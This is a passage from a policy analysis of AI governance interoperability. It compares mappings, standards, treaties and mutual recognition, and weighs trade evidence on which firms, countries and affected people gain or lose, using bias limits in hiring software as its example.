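- **Nanomaterials.** European laboratories measured very small particles in different ways and had no standard definitions, so they could not classify materials consistently. A project called NanoDefine developed tested methods and an online tool, which made the rules clearer for regulators and manufacturers.
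- **Environmental maps.** An EU directive known as INSPIRE required member states to publish geographical data, for instance on river basins, in common formats. It set the duties in phases and came with support for poorer states. Data became easier to use across borders, but the technical rules were rigid and countries applied them unevenly.
- **Telecommunications.** Countries agreed on common telegraph protocols in 1865. Cable-cutting in the First World War, and much later Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance, showed that shared protocols aren't enough without ways to verify whom and what to trust.
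- **The internet.** Engineers developed its basic protocols by open consensus, and US government purchasing helped them spread. National controls on content and data have since begun to split the network again.

CEIMIA draws sensible advice from the four cases, such as agreeing on definitions and measurements early. But two of the cases took place within the EU, where a common legislature could define the subject or require countries to take part. Those two support using standards alongside shared legislation more than they support using standards instead of it.

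Anyone who didn't follow the standards for the internet or the telegraph couldn't connect, so they had an immediate reason to comply. Hiring software, by contrast, works without a risk manifest. Drawing on work by Roberts and Ziosi, Chin and colleagues similarly argue that there is comparatively little demand for standards that connect advanced AI systems to one another, and that companies usually need regulatory, commercial or reputational pressure before they adopt standards that protect other people from harm.

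Governments could supply that pressure by citing a standard in law. CEIMIA recommends this, along with faster work on mappings, the use of public purchasing, and mutual recognition agreements that let audit results count in several countries. It treats mapping and standards as parts of the same programme, not as alternatives.

Citing a standard in law also gives the people who write it much more power. Some participants in the April discussion noted that civil society groups and small organisations find it hard to take part in ISO's processes, and that bodies outside Europe have little influence over the EU's AI standards, even though these may become the benchmark for everyone. Participants disagreed about whether human rights requirements belong in technical standards. One thought including them would destroy the consensus that makes standards work, while others replied that standards writers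 must comply with human rights and constitutional law anyway. The question is hard to avoid with hiring software, because choosing a limit of 0.80 or 0.90 is partly a decision about what older applicants are entitled to.

### The case for common binding rules

For the most serious risks, there may be no two requirements for a mapping to connect, and no one with a reason to follow a standard. Schwab and colleagues found that, of the 20 jurisdictions they studied, only the EU and South Korea base duties on a property of the model itself. In the others, duties depend on who uses a system and for what. They also found that every duty to report an incident covers only what one organisation can see within its own control, so none of the 20 would require anyone to report a danger visible only across several companies' models.

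In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) used a wider but rougher method and found a bleaker result. He scored 21 laws, voluntary frameworks and company policies on how well they deal with 29 risks, grouped into eight categories. In 58% of the document-category pairs, the document didn't address the risks. Only 2% had specific provisions backed by enforcement, nearly all of them in two EU laws. One person chose the documents and scored them, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but Schwab and colleagues also found a shortage of enforcement when they read individual provisions.

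The argument for common rules depends on who bears the harm. If Colorado tolerates more bias in hiring software than France, applicants in Colorado suffer the consequences, and they can vote for a different legislature. French law still protects applicants when an employer in Lyon uses the tool. But if one country lets a developer release a model that makes it much easier to produce a biological weapon, people in every other country share the danger, and no change to their own laws removes it. Developers may also prefer to work where the rules are lightest. Governments therefore have a reason to agree on minimum rules for such models that doesn't apply to hiring tools.

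The usual comparison is with aviation, where countries differ on passengers' rights and airport taxes, but an airline can't choose which country's airworthiness standards to follow on each flight. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar comparison in November 2026, when he told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned trust because governments held their makers to account.

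The main difficulty is getting the right countries to agree. Developers in the United States and China build most of the most capable models, so a treaty without those two countries would leave out most of the activity it was meant to control. Schwab and colleagues cite Anton Leicht's argument that international agreements can't bind a US government that regards control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity. Wasi and colleagues also expect treaties to stall, which is one reason they prefer standards. They are probably right that treaties would be slow, but the companies with the most dangerous models may have the least need for a file that makes it easier to sell hiring software abroad.

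Governments can close some gaps without a treaty. Eleven of the jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' sample have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's has the power to act on what it finds. The other governments could grant their bodies this power through their own laws. Doing so would give them more control over which models people use in their territory, but not over what a developer builds and runs elsewhere.

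### What harmonisation is on offer

Four current efforts could make rules more alike, and they differ greatly in whom they bind.

| Effort | Who is bound? | To what? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC standards, such as 42001 | Only organisations that adopt one, or have to under a contract or law | The practices set out in the standard |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | States that ratify it, once it is in force | Keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
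| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Nobody legally; nine governments and nine companies made political commitments | Working on common evaluation, disclosure and incident reporting |
| UN Secretary-General's call, November 2026 | Nobody | Countries are asked to develop a global framework within a year |

The ISO/IEC standards are the most detailed of the four, and the hiring company can use them today. But countries whose companies all follow ISO/IEC 42001 can still set different limits for bias or any other risk.

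The **Council of Europe** is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its convention is the only treaty among the four. Governments that join must have measures to identify and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must provide remedies for people whose rights it violates. These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each government can decide how to deal with the risks from other companies, so two countries could both comply while one bans a hiring tool and the other only publishes advice about it. The convention therefore harmonises what governments must protect, but not most of the requirements on companies.

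Countries outside the Council of Europe can also join. According to Schwab and colleagues, 11 non-European or non-member states took part in the negotiations, five of them in Latin America. None was from Africa, South Asia or South-East Asia. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the responsible committee in 2025, after the text was final.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) concerns the most advanced models. It lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK as signatories on 9 November, along with companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not on the list.

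The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating these models and managing their risks, "building on existing frameworks". They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public collection of material such as test methods and results. Developers commit to disclosing what their models can do and the known risks, being able to shut down models under their control, and supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

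Most of this harmonises methods. On rules, the signatories promise to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, so each country still decides what is safe enough. There is no deadline or penalty. The standard format could still be valuable because safety institutes have had so much trouble comparing results. It resembles what Wasi and colleagues propose for AI products in general.

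The UN call came two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres urged countries to develop a framework within a year, with credible and independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) says he suggested starting with agreement on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he asked the Security Council for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of verifying their risks.

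This is the most ambitious of the four, and so far it is only a request. It is unclear whether Guterres wants a treaty. In Xinhua's account of his Security Council speech, he called for a "legally binding instrument" on autonomous weapons but used the looser term "multilateral framework" for AI risks in general. Governments could satisfy the call for a "framework" with a declaration much like the one from Paris. At the same summit in Barbados, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, which suggests that strict common limits may be hard to agree on.

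### When a mapping is enough

A mapping can achieve much of what common rules would when the requirements concern processes and records. The hiring company can then start from one set of documents and use a good mapping to see what else each country requires. The mapping has to compare the two frameworks directly, show which requirements have no match, and state any difference in threshold, assessor or penalty. Someone also has to update it when either text changes.

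Companies can manage differences in strictness as long as meeting the stricter rule also satisfies the looser one. If one country allows a selection ratio of 0.80 and another requires 0.90, the seller can design for 0.90. A frontier developer can meet both New York's and California's deadlines for incident reports by meeting New York's, which is shorter. Following the stricter rule costs more, but it requires no agreement between governments.

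Authorities in other countries can also trust evidence more if someone other than the seller produced it. Tanner and colleagues describe a programme in Singapore that pairs companies with outside testers for specific concerns, including discrimination in hiring. Demand was strong enough that Singapore added an accreditation scheme for testers, without passing a law. A report from an accredited tester wouldn't bind a European authority, but together with a precise mapping it would give the authority useful evidence.

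A mapping cannot resolve a contradiction between two rules. If one country requires bias tests by ethnicity and another forbids companies to collect data on ethnicity, the mapping will show the conflict, but one of the governments will have to change its law or grant an exception. A mapping also cannot oblige an authority to accept results from another country.

Mapping is also the wrong tool where a lenient rule in one country endangers people in another. If a country sets no limit on releasing models that could help someone make a biological weapon, a developer working there might use a mapping to comply with every framework that applies to it and still release such a model. Preventing that requires a common minimum that binds the countries where developers build these models, and neither the United States nor China signed the declaration in Paris.

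## Who gains when regimes are declared interoperable?

Who gains from interoperability depends on what has changed in law, although companies and governments usually present it as good for everyone. When the United States and Singapore called their frameworks interoperable in 2023, no company gained or lost the right to sell anything. The benefits were some time saved comparing documents and some good publicity. Binding recognition changes which rules a company must follow or who checks them, so it can shift sales from one company to another and change how well the law protects the people affected by their products.

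Nobody appears to have measured either effect for AI. The closest evidence comes from estimates of what AI rules cost and from studies of trade in manufactured goods, food and data.

### What compliance costs

The Brussels think tank CEPS (2021) estimated that a provider of high-risk AI would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system from scratch, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. CEPS was responding to a claim that a small business could face costs of up to €400,000 for one product. The estimate is based on the first draft of the EU AI Act, and a company that already has such a system would pay less. Still, €330,000 is about 17% of a year's sales for a company that sells €2 million of hiring software annually, and 0.03% for one with sales of €1 billion.

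American figures are rougher. Fortune's commentary *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) describes a hiring tool that has to satisfy California, Colorado and New York City, each with its own definitions. It cites industry estimates that compliance adds about 17% to the cost of an AI system, and that California's privacy and cybersecurity rules alone cost a small business nearly $16,000 a year. Colorado has since replaced its law with a narrower one. HKS Student Policy Review's *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back* argues from the experience of one autonomous-driving start-up, PerceptIn, that differing rules around the world favour established firms.

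These are estimates of the cost of compliance. Interoperability can save only the part that comes from duplicated work, and figures for that part are harder to find. A post on Futurium, a European Commission discussion site, suggests that small firms could save €4,000 to €8,000 a year by reusing compliance work. The author assumed a saving of 120 to 240 staff hours and multiplied it by an average labour cost of €33.30, so the estimate depends on the assumed hours. Even if they are right, the saving would be only 6% to 11% of the yearly maintenance cost that CEPS estimated.

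The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a much larger figure, forecasting savings of up to €5 billion by 2029, but these would come from simplifying the EU's own digital rules. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticises the estimates as one-sided and warns that looser rules could entrench the large foreign companies that already dominate some markets.

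### Why the size of a company matters

*Regionalism in Standards* (Chen and Mattoo, 2004) uses a simple model that helps explain who gains. A company pays a fixed cost, F, for each set of rules it complies with, plus a cost per unit that rises with the strictness of the rules. If N markets share one set of rules and the company earns V in each after unit costs, it will enter them when N × V exceeds F.

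Suppose meeting one country's rules costs €200,000, and a small seller of hiring software could earn €150,000 before compliance costs in each of two countries. With separate rules it would lose €50,000 in each, so it stays out of both. If each country accepts compliance with the other's rules, the seller pays €200,000 once, earns €300,000 and makes a profit of €100,000. A large seller that earns €2 million in each country would have entered both anyway, so it saves €200,000 but has to compete with the small seller.

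A declaration of interoperability has much less effect. If a mapping cut the cost of complying with the second rulebook from €200,000 to €190,000, the small seller would still lose money in both countries.

Recognition doesn't guarantee success for the small seller either, because it also makes entry easier for other companies. If competition reduced the seller's earnings to €90,000 per country, it would earn €180,000 in total, which is less than its fixed cost, so it would stay out again.

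Chen and Mattoo assume that companies don't build to the strictest rules and sell the same product everywhere. That is reasonable for many physical goods, because a stricter standard makes every unit more expensive. A software company can often sell one version that meets the strictest rules, because it pays for a better bias test once rather than for every copy. Separate rules may therefore add less cost for AI than for goods, at least when the rules differ only in strictness.

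### Multinational developers

Large developers sell in many countries, so they have the most duplicated work to avoid. There is some evidence that large firms also gain most from broad trade agreements. Neri-Lainé, Orefice and Ruta (2025), in *Deep Trade Agreements and Heterogeneous Firms' Exports*, studied companies in 31 developing countries between 2000 and 2020. They measured an agreement's depth by counting the policy areas, such as investment, competition or technical standards, that its legally enforceable terms cover. Each additional area raised large firms' exports by 0.4% to 0.6% and reduced small firms' exports by 0.4% to 0.5%. For highly productive firms in international supply chains, the increase was 0.7%.

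The effect of covering one area is small, but the effects add up, since the deeper agreements in the sample cover 14 areas and the shallowest cover two. Neri-Lainé and colleagues used several methods to check that the agreements caused the change, which makes the result fairly convincing for trade agreements as a whole. It is weaker evidence about recognition, which is only one part of such agreements.

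Large companies can also lose from interoperability, because complicated foreign rules keep smaller rivals away. *On the Heterogeneous Effects of Market Access Barriers* found that when Latin American countries introduced new tariffs and other barriers between 2000 and 2014, large Peruvian exporters sold more and were less likely to stop exporting, while small exporters suffered. A multinational with a big compliance department might therefore prefer a mapping, which saves its staff some time, to full recognition, which would also let in competitors. No source shows that any AI company has reasoned this way, and large companies publicly argue for less fragmentation.

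### Small firms

Small firms should gain most from any arrangement that removes a fixed cost. In a report summarised in Zawya's *AI could increase global real trade growth by 14% by 2040*, the World Trade Organization warns that fragmented AI rules may particularly affect small firms' opportunities to trade. The trade evidence partly supports this, but it conflicts with the result of Neri-Lainé and colleagues.

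In VoxEU's *The Economics of Deep Trade Agreements*, Fernandes, Lefebvre and Rocha examine how trade agreements' provisions on technical rules affect exporters of different sizes. They used customs records covering every exporter in Chile, Colombia and Peru from 1996 to 2015, and divided the exporters into three groups by their initial share of each foreign market. When an agreement with the most extensive provisions on technical rules took effect, the smallest exporters' sales rose by about 40% and the largest exporters' by about 10%. They controlled for tariff cuts and for the rest of the agreement.

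The World Bank gives separate figures for food-safety rules from the same research. Agreements with mutual recognition raised small firms' food and farm exports by 40% and had no significant effect on large firms. Harmonisation raised small firms' exports by 50% and large firms' by about 15%.

Both sets of results can be right. Neri-Lainé and colleagues count every policy area in an agreement, and they acknowledge that particular provisions may suit small firms better. Interoperability of AI frameworks is more like the provisions on technical rules than an entire trade agreement, which is a reason to give the Latin American results more weight here. But only five of the 38 agreements in the Latin American study recognise food-safety rules, and only one recognises technical rules for other products. The evidence on recognition therefore comes mostly from food exporters, whose products an inspector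 can sample at the border.

In the same study, smaller exporters gained more than larger ones when agreements had stronger duties to publish rules and notify others of changes, even without recognition. Clear information may therefore be worth more to a company that can't afford a lawyer in each country. A precise, up-to-date crosswalk could have a similar effect, though the duties in the study were part of treaties and a crosswalk creates no duties.

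Voluntary standards can also help. *No Double Standards* (2019), published by the Bank of Canada, tracks cases in which a national standards body accredited a standard that another country also used. Existing exporters then sold more, and new firms began exporting. This is encouraging for voluntary standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, but *No Double Standards* notes that mandatory rules shut out any company that doesn't comply, and so affect small and large firms differently.

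A mapping could save the hiring company money, but its large competitors would save too. Only recognition of rules would spare it much of the fixed cost of selling in a second market.

### Governments that supply the reference point

When others use a government's framework as the reference point, that government can influence companies outside its jurisdiction. Its own companies also benefit because they already know the framework. The main reference points are NIST's framework for voluntary practice and the EU's rules for binding regulation. Many of the mappings described earlier start from NIST's text.

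Harmonisation in Europe shows how a few governments can set the standard for others. Chen and Mattoo cite David Vogel's research that the richest members, which had the strictest rules, used their influence to keep common standards close to their own. Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands therefore had to change little. Their imports from other countries in the harmonised area rose by 43%, compared with 29% for countries that probably had to tighten their rules. Customers in the strict countries got more imports that met their existing rules, while local producers faced more competition.

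The closest comparison for AI is the EU's adequacy decisions, which recognise that other countries protect personal data adequately. In *Digital trade, data protection and the EU adequacy club*, Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues (2026) examined the 14 decisions made between 2000 and 2020 and found that digital trade between the EU and the recognised countries grew 7% to 9% more than other trade between them. In an earlier draft, Ferracane and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference between the recognised countries' digital trade with the EU and that of other countries in the five years before a decision, which makes it more likely that the decision contributed to the growth.

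The result concerns a binding decision that removed a legal obstacle, so it can't be used to predict that a joint statement about voluntary AI frameworks would raise trade by 7%. Even a binding decision about AI might have a different effect, since a company with permission to move data may still have to test its product.

Other governments and companies will object when a framework they use as a reference changes, so a government that wants them to keep using its framework has less freedom to rewrite it. This constraint is weak while the framework is voluntary, and the mappings with Singapore and Japan did not stop the White House from ordering changes to NIST's framework.

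### Small trading states

Singapore has a small domestic market, so its companies need access to foreign markets and its government needs foreign companies to invest. Being an early and convenient partner on AI rules can help with both. *AI to boost global trade by 40 per cent*, from Singapore's investment agency, EDB, reports that the World Trade Organization praised the country's practical approach and its AI safety institute. The agency has an interest in publicising this praise, and praise isn't evidence of extra trade, but a declaration of interoperability can improve a country's reputation even if it changes no rules.

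The data decisions suggest that small states gain much more from a link to a large market than from links to one another. Recognised countries could also exchange Europeans' data among themselves, but Ferracane and colleagues found that digital trade between them increased only if the United States was in the group. If that holds for AI, a recognition agreement between Singapore and New Zealand would be worth less than one between Singapore and the EU.

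A small state also has little control over whether a larger one recognises it. When the EU decides which countries to assess for data protection, it considers its overall political relationship with them. Many countries have copied its data law, but only a few of them have been recognised, while the United States has been recognised three times without having a comparable law. A government could similarly rewrite its AI rules to resemble the EU AI Act, impose the costs on its own companies and still not be recognised.

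### Countries outside an agreement

Poorer countries are often outside agreements. Chen and Mattoo studied what happens to them, using trade among 42 countries, 14 of them developing, from 1986 to 2001. The agreements were mostly European. Chen and Mattoo compared trade in each industry before and after an agreement, allowing for changes in supply and demand. The table shows the change in exports from countries outside an agreement to countries inside it.

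| Type of agreement | Rich countries outside | Developing countries outside |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonisation, average | +34% | −16% |
| Harmonisation, markets that already had strict rules | +57% | +5% |
| Harmonisation, markets that probably tightened their rules | +27% | −22% |
| Mutual recognition only for products made by members | −28% | −39% |
| Mutual recognition for products made anywhere | Increase | Larger increase |

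Harmonisation probably has this pattern because stricter rules cost companies in poorer countries more, while companies in rich countries can spread the cost over larger sales. In *EU-US trade deal*, Mattoo gives the example of aflatoxin, a poison that mould produces in food. When the EU set a common limit in the late 1990s, eight members tightened theirs sharply, and African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to Europe may have fallen by as much as $670 million.

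Who gains from mutual recognition depends on rules of origin, which determine where a product counts as having been made. If an agreement covers only products made in member countries, outside producers still have to pass separate checks in each country, while their competitors pass one. Outsiders also benefit if the agreement covers products from anywhere.

The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. When Chen and Mattoo allowed for changing relations between pairs of countries, outsiders' average gain from open recognition fell from 118% to 29%, and their loss from restricted recognition grew from 38% to 51%. In a later version of the paper, Chen and Mattoo (2012) write more cautiously that harmonisation "may reduce the exports of excluded countries".

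For AI, stricter rules could do less harm, because they add little to the cost of each copy of a program, but restrictive rules of origin could do just as much. It would also be hard to decide where an AI product comes from. If a company in Nairobi builds a hiring tool on an American model and runs it on servers in Ireland, an agreement limited to American and European products might cover the tool or exclude it, depending on the wording.

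Mattoo suggests two protections for outsiders. The first is that governments should prefer recognition to harmonisation, without restrictive rules of origin. The second is that if they do harmonise, they should start from the less strict standard unless credible evidence shows it is too weak. The first would help the company in Nairobi. The second is riskier for AI, because evidence that a rule is too weak may appear only after a product has harmed people.

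### Countries without their own AI regulator

Tshilidzi Marwala argues in United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* that countries with few officials who understand AI could gain from rules that others have written and tested. If their laws follow international technical standards, he writes, these countries can have trustworthy governance without building complex regulatory structures of their own. A ministry could, for example, require suppliers of hiring software to show a certificate of compliance with an ISO standard, instead of employing its own team to examine each product.

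This would be better than having no rules. But somebody would still have to notice when a certified product does harm, and the country would depend on foreign assessors who might never have tested it in a local language. The safety institutes' joint exercises showed how much results can differ between languages. The standard might also leave out what matters most locally, particularly if nobody from the country helped write it.

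When two governments declare their regimes interoperable, a third country gets free reference material. Its companies might lose sales under a binding agreement that excludes them. Its citizens would gain protection only if their own government adopted the rules.

### Who took part in shaping the goal

When Singapore and the United States announced their mapping in October 2023, they also held a business roundtable on AI safety and innovation. Singapore's minister for communications and information, Josephine Teo, chaired it with the US deputy secretary of commerce, Don Graves. According to MDDI, the American participants were Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Splunk. The Singapore side was AvePoint, CorgiAI, Grab, Nium, Resaro.ai, ST Engineering and the AI Verify Foundation, which looks after the framework the two governments had just mapped.

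The participants agreed that it was important to reduce fragmentation and make frameworks more interoperable. They also called for cooperation to be "inclusive and representative", although MDDI lists no civil society group, trade union or third country among them. That is normal for a business roundtable, and the companies could not have changed the mapping, which the two agencies had already finished. But the event does show that the governments sought companies' support for the next steps.

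Salesforce has made the most detailed public case for common reporting. Its chief ethical and humane use officer, Paula Goldman, wrote on the OECD's blog in July 2026 that regulatory fragmentation is a main obstacle to responsible use of AI because countries define risk and transparency differently. She added that AI products now pass through many companies, from model developers and cloud companies to the businesses that use them, which makes it easier to lose track of who is accountable. A common framework would give all of them the same terms to describe what they do.

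The second argument is good and would apply even if every country had the same law. Salesforce also has a commercial interest. Its head of global public policy, Aliki Foinikopoulou, wrote in an earlier post, *Building a responsible AI future*, that business customers require responsible AI. A company that sells to businesses in many countries can answer many of their questions with one published report. Other companies want much the same, and Business at OECD, which represents the private sector at the organisation, asks for interoperable approaches that build on existing law.

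Civil society groups have had some access. OECD Watch, for example, commented on the due diligence guidance, though the final text left out several things it had asked for. Poorer countries have had less access. Many of them had no part in negotiating the Council of Europe's convention, and the first HAIP reporting framework was closed to companies from some of them.

Large companies can afford to send staff to all of these meetings. Neri-Lainé and colleagues cite research that large multinationals dominate lobbying on trade agreements and press for deeper ones. A similar imbalance in AI could affect which kind of interoperability governments choose, though it would not make interoperability a bad idea. Companies save money when governments accept one another's paperwork, while a common complaints procedure would mostly help people who don't attend the meetings.

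### Choosing the laxer regime

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a business to fall under the most lenient of several sets of rules. Marwala compares it to merchants avoiding a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. A developer that finds one country's safety tests too burdensome might move its work to a country with looser ones.

Many products have to meet the rules of the place where they are sold, so a company can't avoid those rules by moving. A company that sells a hiring tool in France, for example, has to meet EU rules wherever its engineers work. That could change if countries recognized each other's rules. Suppose country A sets the minimum ratio between age groups' selection rates at 0.90, country B sets it at 0.80, and the two declare their rules legally equivalent. A company whose tool scores 0.82 could comply with B's rules and sell in both countries. Its competitors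 would then have little reason to meet A's minimum, and A would in effect have adopted B's.

The company could not do this under a declaration like the one between Singapore and the United States, because A would still apply its own limit. It also could not do this under recognition of assessments alone, because an assessor in B would have to test the tool against A's limit of 0.90. The company could still look for the most lenient assessor, which is one reason regulators want to check foreign assessors themselves.

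Marwala proposes three remedies:

- Governments should recognise one another's core safety standards and agree, through bodies such as the UN and the G20, on which AI risks are unacceptable.
- National laws should follow international technical standards.
- Developers should need a "governance passport" to enter a market, meaning a record that others can audit of how they trained, tested and monitor a model.

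Mutual recognition can make arbitrage easier, even though the proposal intends it as a remedy. The proposal works only if the shared standards are strict enough that even the most lenient country in the group is acceptable to the others. Someone competent would also have to check that the passport's contents are true, as with the risk manifest.

But recognition can come with conditions. Country A could accept B's record-keeping rules but keep its own limit on bias. It could also insist that B enforce its law, and could withdraw recognition if B weakens that law, much as California must do with federal standards.

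Some conditions would hurt the wrong companies. Country A might try to stop companies from shopping around by accepting B's approval only for products developed in B. Chen and Mattoo found that this type of condition, a restrictive rule of origin, was the most damaging to exporters in developing countries. A minimum standard for every product would deal with the problem more fairly.

It is unclear whether any company has yet engaged in regulatory arbitrage in AI, and Marwala names none that has. Companies have had almost no opportunity to do it through recognition, because no two governments appear to have agreed to treat each other's AI rules as equivalent. Arbitrage through relocation is harder to rule out, since a company may choose a country for its electricity, staff or taxes as well as its rules, and is unlikely to disclose that it moved to avoid a safety test.

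### People harmed by AI systems

The gains are least certain for people harmed by AI systems. If developers document their products in a common way, an investigator in one country can learn from a failure in another, and an applicant's lawyer may find the relevant test more easily. People in countries without AI rules could also benefit if sellers supply everyone with the version they built for a stricter market.

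A declaration of interoperability doesn't change anyone's legal rights. It could harm people indirectly, though, if an employer hears that two frameworks are "interoperable" and assumes that a foreign report can replace its own checks.

Binding recognition of weaker rules could directly harm applicants. If a tool shortlists 30% of applicants in the most successful age group, a minimum ratio of 0.90 requires it to shortlist at least 27% in the least successful group, while a minimum of 0.80 requires only 24%. Among 10,000 applicants in that group, up to 300 more people could miss the shortlist under the weaker rule. A study of compliance costs would include the seller's saving but not these rejections, and most of the people affected would never know why they had been rejected.

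The trade studies can't resolve this because they measure exports, and whether a 40% rise in sales is good depends on whether the products are safe. Ferracane and colleagues also measured trade, not whether companies handled people's data any better. To judge an AI agreement fairly, governments would have to collect data on complaints, error rates and successful compensation claims before and after it took effect.

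They would also have to decide where a wronged applicant can complain, and under which country's rules. Two EU–US data arrangements were struck down partly because they gave Europeans weak redress, so companies that benefit from recognition also have reason to want this settled early.
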